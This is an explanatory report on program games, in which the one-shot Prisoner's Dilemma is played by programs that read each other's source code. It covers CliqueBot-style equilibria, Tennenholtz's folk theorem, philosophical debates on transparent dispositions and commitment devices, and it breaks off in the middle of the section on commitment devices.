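# Program games and the Prisoner's Dilemma: when reading an opponent's source code changes the game

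## What is a program game?

In a program game, each player's only move is to submit a computer program that will choose an action for them. Each program can read the others' source code before it chooses, and the chosen actions determine the players' payoffs. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have studied these games since the 1980s. Most of that work starts from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game played once, in which sound reasoning by each player leads to an outcome that both like less than another possible outcome.

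### The game underneath

Every program game has a base game, the ordinary game whose actions the programs finally choose. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, illustrates the Prisoner's Dilemma with two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both share than if neither does. Each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open, and the worst case for either is to be the only one who shares. Call sharing "cooperate" and refusing "defect", and attach numbers:

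| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is Row's payoff, and the second is Column's. The payoffs are illustrative, and the calculations that use them, here and below, are this report's own. Any four payoffs ranked in the same order make a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting gives Row one unit more in both cases, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do, or even assume that Column is rational. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, which means it does better against everything the opponent might do. Column has the same payoffs and can reason the same way, so both defect and get 0, although both would have gotten 2 by cooperating.

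A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is one, because a player who switches alone to cooperation drops from 0 to −1. In every other outcome, a player who cooperates would gain by defecting, going from 2 to 3 if the other player cooperates and from −1 to 0 if the other defects. Randomising adds no other equilibrium, since anyone who cooperates with some probability would earn more by always defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists a further argument for defecting, that it has the better worst case (0 instead of −1 with these payoffs), but ranks dominance as the most powerful argument.

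Program games also call for a measure of how much the other players can hurt someone. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, given that the player responds as well as possible to what they do. In symbols, for player *i* with payoff function *u*ᵢ,

*v*ᵢ = min over *s*₋ᵢ of ( max over *s*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ).

The other players choose their actions *s*₋ᵢ, possibly at random, to make player *i* as badly off as possible, and player *i* then picks the best reply *s*ᵢ. In the table above, suppose Column cooperates with probability *q*. Row's best reply is always to defect, which earns 3*q* on average, and Column minimizes this by setting *q* to 0. Each player's minimax payoff is therefore 0. Tennenholtz calls this number the threat point. A program can carry out the threat against a player who submits the wrong program, so the threat point sets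 the minimum payoff in the general theorem about what program games can achieve.

### From actions to programs

A program game keeps the two players and the payoff table, but each player chooses a program instead of a move. The rules specify which programs each player may choose. In Tennenholtz's version, the players agree on a programming language, and any well-formed program in that language is allowed. The language is deliberately small, with variables, if-then-else statements, equality tests, and a command DO(*x*, *y*) that means "cooperate with probability *x* and defect with probability *y*". Each player picks one program without knowing which one the other has picked.

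Then the programs swap texts, so that each receives the other's code as its input. The people who wrote them get no second turn. Nobody can revise a program after learning what the other side submitted, and any reaction to the opponent's code has to be in the program already. Both programs now run. Player 1's program *p*₁, with the text of *p*₂ as input, outputs an action, written *p*₁(*p*₂), and player 2's program outputs *p*₂(*p*₁). The last step is to look up this pair of actions in the table of the base game. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes the whole rule in one line. Player *i* receives

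*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *u*ᵢ( *p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁) ).

A program can run forever, and the payoff table doesn't cover a player who never acts, so a program game needs a rule for this case. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program stops, and heavily penalizes anyone who submits a malformed program. Howard limits the time or the number of steps. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives each player a default action, which counts as the player's choice whenever the program fails to produce a legitimate one, and concedes that this is arbitrary. In some games, the default can determine whether any program exists that finds a best reply to every opponent. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, admit only programs that stop against every other admissible program. The choice of rule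 doesn't affect the simple programs described below, because they always stop.

The contest between programmers is now an ordinary game in its own right. It has two players, a set of choices for each (the programs), and a payoff for every pair of choices. The idea of a Nash equilibrium carries over unchanged. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player gains by submitting a different one. For two players, the pair (*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) is a program equilibrium if

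*U*₁(*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) ≥ *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂\*) for every admissible *p*₁,

and the matching condition holds for player 2. The words "every admissible" carry some weight. A pair of programs can pass the test in a poor language and fail it in a richer one that contains a better reply, which is why the set of programs belongs to the definition of the game.

### A program is also a text

Rubinstein points out that we cannot define a strategy as any rule that assigns an action to each strategy the opponent might have. There are 2ᴺ ways to assign "cooperate" or "defect" to the members of a set of *N* strategies, and 2ᴺ is larger than *N*, even for infinite sets, so no set of strategies can contain every possible reaction to itself. Programs avoid this problem because each one is a finite piece of text, and a program can take any finite text as input without having a separate entry for every opponent.

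Tennenholtz credits the underlying idea to the mathematician John von Neumann and his 1945 draft report on the EDVAC, an early electronic computer. A program is both a list of instructions for the machine to carry out and a file that the same program, or another one, can read and compare. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, 1946) explains that one memory can hold both orders and numbers if the orders are in a numerical code and the machine can somehow tell the two apart. That passage is about the layout of a computer's memory, and Tennenholtz applied the idea to games. Once a program is stored in memory as data, a player's strategy can depend on the complete text of the other player's strategy.

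### CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot

Three short programs recur throughout the literature. Their usual names come from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

```
CooperateBot(opponent_text):
    return Cooperate

DefectBot(opponent_text):
    return Defect

CliqueBot(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text == my_own_text:
        return Cooperate
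    else:
        return Defect
```

CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever the opponent's source code. With these programs, a player can still choose either action of the base game without considering the opponent's code. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Howard called this strategy MIRROR, and Oesterheld calls it Cooperate with Copies.

Let Row submit CliqueBot and Column submit DefectBot. Row's program compares the two texts, finds a difference and outputs "defect". Column's program outputs "defect" without looking. Each player gets 0. Had Column submitted CliqueBot as well, both comparisons would have succeeded and each player would have got 2. If these three were the only admissible programs, the full program game would be:

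| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, and would still do so if more programs were added to the list, because no program can earn more than 0 against one that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises is also an equilibrium of the program game, with each player submitting the program that always plays their equilibrium action. Unlike the base game, the program game also has an equilibrium with mutual cooperation, in which both players submit CliqueBot.

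CliqueBot compares source code literally. Howard observed that adding a few spaces to one line produces a different program, which cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. Later authors designed programs that ignore such differences by proving things about the opponent or simulating it.

CliqueBot receives the opponent's text as input, but it also needs its own text, which the pseudocode calls `my_own_text`. It can't store a complete copy of itself, because a program that contains a text plus some instructions is longer than the text. Howard's solution is a program in two parts: a set of instructions, followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's program begins with the quoted text and that the rest of it is the same text again, in quotation marks. Only an exact copy of the program passes both checks. Because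 both checks use the same stored text, the program doesn't need to contain a copy of its entire text. An appendix implements this in BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines again as data, and a line to mark the end.

Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that general-purpose programming languages allow this kind of self-reference, so CliqueBot does not depend on a quirk of BASIC. Tennenholtz avoids the need for a quine by adding a keyword to the language, MYPROGRAM, which stands for the text of the program that contains it. Two players don't need even the keyword, because both can submit "if P1 = P2 then cooperate, else defect", where P1 and P2 denote the two submitted files. Oesterheld notes that the results are the same whether programs get direct access to their own code or must reconstruct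 it.

### The idea from 1984 to 2004

The economist R. Preston McAfee seems to have devised the construction first, in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard came up with it independently and learned of McAfee's work only when his own article was about to go to print.

Howard started from an argument for cooperating that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport put forward in 1966. Rapoport argued that two perfectly rational players in identical positions will reason identically and make the same choice, so Row is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and ought to cooperate. This argument leads quickly into disputes about free will and backwards causation, which Howard avoided. He replaced the people with programs, and assumed that the players know each other's algorithms instead of assuming that they know each other to be rational.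 The idea of players knowing each other's algorithms came from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's entire text) written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues remark that Binmore himself considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

Howard then imagined a tournament with five players who always defect and five who use MIRROR, in which everyone plays everyone else once. With the payoffs used here, each defector scores 0 in total. Each MIRROR player scores 8, from 2 in each of its four games against other MIRROR players and 0 in its five games against defectors.

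Other theorists of the period asked the harder question of whether a program can read any opponent and always give the best reply. Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can always do so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the question has a trivial answer, since defecting is the best reply to either action. Rubinstein more usefully asked about rationality in the choice of machine. He compared three reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does" is not an algorithm, because when both players adopt it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, and the rule doesn't determine which one occurs. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires knowledge of intentions that depend in turn on one's own action. "I cooperate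 if and only if my opponent is like me" avoids both problems, because a machine can check it by reading its opponent's code, and two machines that follow this rule are in equilibrium.

Tennenholtz named the concept, defined a formal language for the programs, and extended the treatment to any finite number of players. Howard had wanted to clarify a philosophical argument, but Tennenholtz was thinking of software that acts for its users on the internet, such as eBay's automatic bidding agents, and saw programs that read one another as a practical possibility.

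### The code that runs

In the payoff rule *u*ᵢ( *p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁) ) each program appears twice. In *p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₁ is a program that is running, and in *p*₂(*p*₁) it is a text that the other program reads. Using the same symbol for both assumes that the text being read is the program that runs. This assumption is natural in Tennenholtz's setting, where both players send their files to one shared computer that compares and executes them. The computer determines which actions the programs select, but Tennenholtz adds that it need not be the authority that carries those actions out. Rubinstein stipulates that each machine receives a description of the other, and calls the assumption "very strong". In an ordinary equilibrium a player may know how others behave from having watched them for a long time, but here the player has to know the algorithm itself.

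A program game assumes that the code each player shows is the code that chooses their action. To write this formally, let *d*ᵢ be the code that player *i* shows the other player and *r*ᵢ the code that player *i* runs. Player *i*'s payoff is then *u*ᵢ(*r*₁(*d*₂), *r*₂(*d*₁)), and the program game as McAfee's successors defined it is the special case in which *d*₁ = *r*₁ and *d*₂ = *r*₂. Without this restriction, both players can show CliqueBot while Row runs DefectBot. Column's program compares the texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so Row gets 3 and Column gets −1.

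## Is a program game still a Prisoner's Dilemma?

In 2009, readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and decision theory, argued over whether a contest between programs that read each other's source code was a Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument began under "Re-formalizing PD", a post that the forum's *Prisoner's Dilemma* index dates to 28 April and credits to the pseudonymous contributor cousin_it. The post described one-shot matches in which each program receives the other's code. It proposed a program that cooperates if the opponent's code begins with the same block of text as its own.

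A commenter objected that the program game was a different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma. The proposed program works only if a trusted third party guarantees that the code each program receives is the code the other one will run. The commenter argued that a real Prisoner's Dilemma has no such party, and that without one there is no point in seeing the code. Cousin_it agreed that the game was different but defended it as a model. Real agents usually know something about each other, which the classical dilemma leaves out, and cousin_it thought the natural first step was to study agents who know everything about each other. The commenter replied that the post had used the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" throughout.

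The commenter then suggested that people rarely face the dilemma without some infrastructure that pushes them to cooperate, such as courts, traffic police or religion, and called the combination "PD+I". The commenter thought religion was the closest match to reading source code, since people appear to cooperate more with those who share their beliefs. Cousin_it agreed, and found courts less interesting because they only change the payoffs. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde has since used "infrastructure" in much the same sense, for mechanisms that designers can build into multi-agent AI systems to support cooperation, and introduced CoopEval, a framework for comparing them.

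The original dilemma also involves a third party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the familiar story, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal. The prisoners have to believe the prosecutor, or the payoffs are not the ones in the table. But the prosecutor vouches only for the payoffs, and tells neither prisoner anything about how the other will choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who usually get the credit for discovering the game, were interested in games without binding agreements. Each player submits a certified program alone, so it isn't an agreement, but it does bind that player, and the opponent's program can read what it binds them to. The commenter was therefore right that the guarantee is an addition to the game.

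### What one more program changes

If CooperateBot and DefectBot are the only programs allowed, the program game is the base game with its moves renamed, and DefectBot strictly dominates CooperateBot.

Adding CliqueBot to the allowed programs does not change any payoff in the base game. The table gives only Row's payoffs. Its first three columns are the three-program game from the previous section, and the last column adds an opponent that cooperates if it reads DefectBot's text and defects otherwise.

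| Row submits | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot | against a program that cooperates only with DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In each of the first three columns, DefectBot still earns one unit more than CooperateBot. CliqueBot earns the same as DefectBot against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but it earns 2 instead of 0 against its own copy. In the three-program game, CliqueBot therefore weakly dominates DefectBot, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. Dominance, which Howard considered the most powerful argument for defecting, now favours a program that sometimes cooperates.

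This reversal depends on the short list of programs. In the last column, DefectBot earns 3 and CliqueBot earns 0. Someone could write a similar opponent for any program, one that cooperates only with that program's exact text. Against this opponent, that program earns at least 2 and every other program earns 0 or less. So if players may submit any program, no program dominates any other, and neither "always defect" nor "submit CliqueBot" is safe advice without some idea of what the opponent will submit.

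The Stanford Encyclopedia entry has useful terms for what has happened. It calls a game a "dominance PD" if the selfish outcome, which everyone likes less than the cooperative one, results from each player choosing a dominant move. It calls a game an "equilibrium PD" if the selfish outcome is the only Nash equilibrium. With two moves per player the definitions coincide, but with more moves they can come apart. The three-program game satisfies neither definition. DefectBot isn't dominant, and although two DefectBots are in equilibrium, so are two CliqueBots. (That CliqueBot also survives against every other program anyone could write takes a short proof, which comes in the next section.)

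Conditional strategies alone don't make cooperation an equilibrium. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days, so one must decide whether to help before the other does. The second farmer can copy whatever the first one did, but the encyclopedia's analysis finds that the only equilibrium is still mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, a second mover who has already received help gets 3 by refusing to return it and 2 by returning it. The first mover can work this out and so doesn't help. The game no longer has dominant moves, but it is still an equilibrium PD.

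Hume's second farmer responds to the first farmer's action, but the first farmer has nothing to respond to. The game theorist Nigel Howard (not the Howard who invented MIRROR) worked out what happens if the first player, Row, can respond to the *rule* of the second player, Column. Column chooses among four rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy Row's action, or do the opposite. Row chooses an action for each rule Column might pick. Suppose Row cooperates against "copy" and defects against the other three, and Column picks "copy". Both cooperate and get 2. If Column switches to "always defect", both defect and Column gets 0. If Column switches to either of the remaining rules, Column cooperates while Row defects, and Column gets −1. If Row switches to defecting against "copy", Column defects too and Row gets 0. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

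Nigel Howard's construction is awkward because, as the Stanford entry points out, somebody has to decide which player imitates and which responds to the imitator. A program game treats the players alike, since each program can respond to the other.

### Fines and repetition

"PD+I" covers infrastructures that work in different ways. A fine, for example, changes the payoffs. If a court takes *f* from anyone who defects, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − *f* instead of 3, and mutual defection yields −*f* each. If *f* is below 1, defection still dominates, and the players still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *f* is above 1, cooperation dominates, and the dilemma is gone. A court that catches only some defectors has to fine them more. With a fine of 5 and a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the average penalty is 0.5, and a player who cares about average payoffs still defects. With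 a three-in-ten chance, the average penalty is 1.5, and that player cooperates.

The court might instead fine players 2 only when they defect against a cooperator. A lone defector then gets 1, a lone cooperator still gets −1, and two defectors still get 0 each. Each player's best reply is now to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. According to the Stanford entry, some of them consider it a better model of human cooperation than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the problem of cooperation has no solution because cooperating is never an equilibrium.

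The three-program game resembles a stag hunt in having both a good and a bad equilibrium, but submitting CliqueBot is less risky than hunting the stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing and would have done better hunting a hare, while a player who submits CliqueBot and meets DefectBot gets 0, the same as DefectBot would have earned. The court had to change the payoffs to create the second equilibrium, whereas in the program game it comes from what the players can submit and what their programs can read.

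Repetition leaves the payoffs of each round alone and adds more rounds. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another one, and that both players use a strategy known as GRIM, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Two GRIM players expect

2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2 / (1 − *p*).

A player who defects in the first round gets 3 and can expect at most 0 from then on. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if 2 / (1 − *p*) is at least 3, that is, if *p* is at least one third. If the players know which round is the last, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Both would defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first round. Kavka and Carroll observed that common knowledge of any upper limit on the number of rounds is enough for this argument.

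Repeated games and program games both let players base their choices on information about the opponent. In a repeated game, this information is the opponent's past conduct, which nobody needs to certify because the players saw it happen. But there is no past conduct to consider in the first round, and players can carry out threats only if there are later rounds. In a program game, the opponent's source code is available before anyone acts, so a single round is enough. However, the code shown could be false, so someone has to guarantee that it is accurate.

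### Gauthier, Danielson and Binmore

Philosophers had been having a similar argument about people since the 1980s. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier asked what kind of person it pays to be. A "constrained maximizer", in his terms, cooperates with those who would cooperate in return and defects against everyone else. If people could see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximizers would recognize each other and get 2 each, while someone disposed always to defect would get 0 from them. (Gauthier also considered people whose dispositions are only partly visible, a case that belongs with the question of how reliable a guarantee must be.)

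MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition, because it brings the highest utility a person can practically get in dealing with others of the same kind. Second, once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many critics accept the first step and reject the second. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two transparent people on a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other's only protection is to become someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. If acting on the best disposition is always rational, it is rational to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

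A program game needs only the first step, because the player makes no decisions after submitting a program. Someone could fully accept Parfit's criticism and still submit CliqueBot, because no other program would get a higher payoff against an opponent's CliqueBot.

Peter Danielson moved Gauthier's argument closer to program games by writing the players as programs that could read and run one another. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. Against CooperateBot, it defects and gets 3, while a constrained maximizer cooperates and gets 2. Taken literally, neither rule determines what happens when it meets itself, so Danielson wrote approximations that cooperate with their own copies. According to the Stanford entry, conditional strategies are more convincing in this setting than in Gauthier's.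 If two transparent people each intend to cooperate, either may drop that intention when the time comes to act. Danielson asked how to design an agent that would do well against many likely opponents, and a designed agent can be unable to drop its rule. The entry adds that "doing well" is still a vague standard when any two programs might meet.

In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), the economist Ken Binmore objects to this whole line of argument. He defends the standard analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma as obviously correct and attributes attempts to refute it to fallacies, calling Gauthier's the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He argues that people can't in fact reliably signal how they are disposed to act, by their facial expressions or by anything else. Even if they could commit themselves to a disposition and have others read it correctly, he argues, they would be playing a game of choosing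 dispositions, which isn't the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The factual complaint applies only partly to programs. Unlike a face, a program has source code, but someone still has to establish that this code is what runs. The logical complaint applies fully, and cousin_it conceded the same point to the LessWrong commenter. It counts against calling the result a solution to the dilemma, but gives no reason to think players of the new game should defect.

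Binmore took this position even though he had himself suggested letting players see each other's Gödel numbers. In the passage that LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues quote in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, the machines are models of the players, and he wanted them to be able to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In a program game, however, the players are separate from the machines and choose them. LaVictoire and colleagues call this an "expanded game", which is a fair description because it still contains the dilemma, as the table that turns the programs' outputs into payoffs.

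*Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality* (Barnes 1997) draws a distinction that shows what the guarantee contributes here. In a "behaviour game" the reward depends on what a player will actually do. In a "disposition game" it depends on what the player is disposed to do when someone checks. Barnes's example of a disposition game is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a host pays the player for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not the player then drinks it. Barnes argues that people who hold the orthodox theory of rationality do better in disposition games than Gauthier's followers. The orthodox players can deliberately give themselves the rewarded disposition, as a kind of planned weakness of will, and can still sometimes gain by not acting on it. He also notes that one type of game easily turns into the other. The toxin puzzle would be a behaviour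 game if the host paid only on a prediction that the player would really drink.

The code a player discloses displays a disposition, and the code it runs determines its behaviour. Barnes's orthodox players exploit the difference between displayed disposition and behaviour, but a guarantee that the disclosed code is the code that runs removes that difference.

### Results that do not carry over

In the early 1950s, John Nash warned against applying results from one game to a similar one. Flood and Dresher had asked two colleagues to play the dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the two did not defect in every round. In comments on a draft of Flood's report, Nash pointed out that this was not evidence against defecting in a single game, because playing a hundred rounds is a different game from playing one.

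Program equilibria likewise don't show that it is rational to cooperate in the original dilemma. CliqueBot earns 2 against its copy because the copy would have defected if it had read a different text. In the original dilemma, nothing Row does can change Column's action, so Row earns one unit less by cooperating, whatever Column does. Some philosophers defend a version of Rapoport's argument for cooperating even there, at least against an exact replica of oneself. Others answer that the replica's choice is causally independent of one's own, so defecting still earns more. Program equilibria can't settle this dispute, because the calculation for CliqueBot uses only the causal fact that a different text produces a different reply, which both sides accept. LaVictoire and colleagues suggest that their results support some of the intuitions behind "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's name for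 this kind of reasoning about replicas, but that support extends only to players who have some way of examining each other.

They defend the subject the same way cousin_it did. They grant that reading an opponent's source code would be unusual even between artificial agents, but argue that real agents normally have some information about each other and that full access is a reasonable limiting case to start from. This is a good reason to study program games, but it doesn't establish that agents who know only a little about each other can cooperate to some degree, because CliqueBot's equilibrium depends on an exact comparison of texts and on certainty that the text will run.

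The original dilemma also does not show that two players who submit CliqueBot are irrational. The case for defecting assumes that Column cooperates whatever Row does, so Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Suppose instead that Column has submitted CliqueBot and the disclosed code is certain to run. If Row submits an exact copy, Row gets 2. If Row submits any other program, Column's program defects, and Row gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Row therefore cannot get the 3 that makes defecting tempting in the original dilemma.

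## What can players achieve when the disclosed code is certain to run?

Suppose the program each player discloses is certain to choose that player's action, and both players know this. Then two CliqueBots are in equilibrium against every program anyone could write. Tennenholtz proved this as his first theorem, and the proof is short.

Suppose Column submits CliqueBot and Row submits a program with a different text. Column's program finds the difference and defects. If Row's program cooperates with probability *x*, Row gets −1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, which averages −*x*. Row therefore earns at most 0, compared with 2 for submitting CliqueBot. By symmetry, Column can't gain by switching either, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

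The proof holds however well Row's program analyzes CliqueBot, because CliqueBot's reply depends only on whether the two texts match. Picking a program at random doesn't help Row either, since if no payoff exceeds 2, their average can't either. The proof also holds for other payoffs, as long as each player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection and mutual defection to cooperating alone.

### Naming a target and a punishment

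CliqueBot cooperates if every player submits the same text and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz's second theorem extends this design to any finite game with any number of players by allowing other actions in place of cooperating and defecting.

Tennenholtz proved that payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if they are *feasible* and *individually rational*. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by each choosing an action, possibly at random. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the minimax payoff. Game theorists call a result of this form a folk theorem, after a similar one for repeated games. Oesterheld credits Rubinstein with a folk theorem for program games as well.

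*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states the first condition more exactly as "feasible (without correlation)". Each of Tennenholtz's programs makes its own random draw, so two programs can't base their actions on the same coin flip.

To reach a chosen outcome, all the players submit the same text, which looks roughly like this:

```
SharedProgram(all_texts, my_index):
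    target[i]        = what player i does if everyone submits this text
    punishment[i][j] = what player j does if player i submits another text

    for each other player i:
        if text of player i != my_own_text:
            play punishment[i][my_index] and stop
    play target[my_index]
```

All players submit the same program text, but they can act differently because each copy looks up its own player's number in the lists. For each possible deviator *i*, the punishment list stores one strategy for each of the other players, and together these strategies hold player *i* to the minimax payoff *v*ᵢ. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so his version contains a separate comparison for each player.

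The proof follows the one for CliqueBot. If everyone submits the shared program, every comparison succeeds and everyone plays the target. If player *i* alone submits something else, every other player's program finds the same mismatch and plays its part in the punishment of player *i*. Player *i* then gets at most *v*ᵢ, whatever the new program does. The target gave player *i* at least *v*ᵢ, so player *i* gains nothing by switching. If two players deviate at once, the program punishes whichever one it checks first, but an equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone.

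This shows that every feasible and individually rational payoff is possible in equilibrium. For two players, there is a short proof that no other payoff is possible. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player game, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least the minimax payoff, whatever the opponent does. A player can submit a program that always plays this strategy, so no equilibrium can give that player less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this program is DefectBot, which guarantees a payoff of at least 0.

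The punishments may also hurt the players who carry them out. In an ordinary one-shot game, an opponent could doubt such a threat. Here, the program's response to a deviator's code is fixed in advance, and the opponent knows that the program will run.

### An unequal equilibrium

The folk theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. Suppose the target is for player 2 always to cooperate and for player 1 to cooperate half the time:

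```
UnequalBot(opponent_text, my_index):
    if opponent_text != my_own_text:
        return Defect
    if my_index == 1:
        return Cooperate with probability 1/2, otherwise Defect
    return Cooperate
```

When both players submit UnequalBot, player 1 gets 2 half the time and 3 half the time, an average of 2.5. Player 2 gets 2 half the time and −1 half the time, an average of 0.5. If either player submitted a different program, the other would defect, and the player who switched would earn at most 0. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. It is also efficient, since no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less.

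In the payoff table used here, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. If player 1 cooperates with probability *x* and player 2 with probability *y*, the average payoffs are

*u*₁ = 3*y* − *x* and *u*₂ = 3*x* − *y*.

If player 2 always cooperates (*y* = 1), their payoff is 3*x* − 1, which is at least 0 when *x* is at least one third. There is an equilibrium at exactly one third, where player 1 gets about 2.67 and player 2 gets 0, the same as under mutual defection. There are also wasteful equilibria. If the target is for both players to cooperate one time in a hundred, each gets 0.02, and neither can do better by submitting a different program.

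UnequalBot needs a slightly broader guarantee than CliqueBot because it randomises. For any program that randomises, a perfect guarantee must cover the source of the randomness as well as the code. If player 1 could make UnequalBot's random draw always come out "defect", player 1 would get 3 and player 2 would get −1, even though the disclosed code ran. This would be an undetectable deviation, a change in behaviour that does not affect anything the opponent observes.

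### Mutual defection is still possible

Certification lets the players cooperate but doesn't make them do so, since two DefectBots remain in equilibrium.

The table below shows what happens if CliqueBot, UnequalBot and DefectBot are the available programs and Row is player 1.

| | CliqueBot | UnequalBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **UnequalBot** | 0, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
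| **DefectBot** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

All three matching pairs are equilibria. Against DefectBot, a player still does no worse by submitting CliqueBot than by submitting DefectBot, which gives the players some reason to leave mutual defection. But Row would rather both players submit UnequalBot, and if Row submits UnequalBot while Column submits CliqueBot, both programs find a mismatch and both players get 0. The theorem doesn't help them choose, although Duclaux and colleagues have simulated which equilibria populations of programs reach.

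Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, compare this difficulty to a real estate office with a large stack of contracts. A buyer and a seller can each sign any of them, but a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so without talking first. Even cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and can't be checked, would probably be enough. Both want to sign the same contract, so each has a reason to believe the other's proposal, though they may still disagree about which contract to sign.

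Changing the procedure can achieve more than conversation can. In *Commitment Design*, a preliminary draft, Xiong (2018) has the players negotiate in rounds. Each round, they take turns announcing the strategies they would commit to, then take turns accepting or rejecting the whole package. If everyone accepts, the package binds them, and breaking it brings a penalty worse than any outcome of the game. If anyone rejects it, they go to the next round. If the last round also fails, they play the base game with no commitments.

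One round is enough for the Prisoner's Dilemma if players must commit to a definite action. Suppose Row announces "cooperate". If Column also announces "cooperate", both accept and get 2. If Column announces "defect", Row rejects the package, because playing without commitments gives Row 0 and cooperating alone gives −1. Column therefore announces "cooperate". If Row instead announces "defect", neither player can get more than 0, because Column would reject any package that left Column cooperating alone. So Row announces "cooperate", and players who reason backwards like this can't end in mutual defection.

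Xiong's general argument is that an extra round can't hurt anyone, because any player can reject the first package and get what the shorter negotiation would have given. As long as the result is inefficient, an extra round improves it for everyone. If the game has finitely many outcomes, the result can't keep improving forever, so with enough rounds it is efficient. This proof covers games in which players move in turn and see each other's moves, and in which nobody is indifferent between two outcomes unless everyone is. For simultaneous moves, Xiong adds a penalty for failed talks, though the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't need one because it has only one equilibrium to fall back on. Players in a program game submit their programs at the same time, without a series of proposals and vetoes, so either can be stuck with a program that doesn't match the other's.

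### Devices that respond to devices

Kalai and colleagues set out a more general theory, in which source code is one kind of *commitment device*. Each player picks a device, which then selects the player's action based on which device the opponent picked. The device may be a program, a lawyer with a known way of negotiating, or a newspaper advertisement that commits a shop to a pricing rule.

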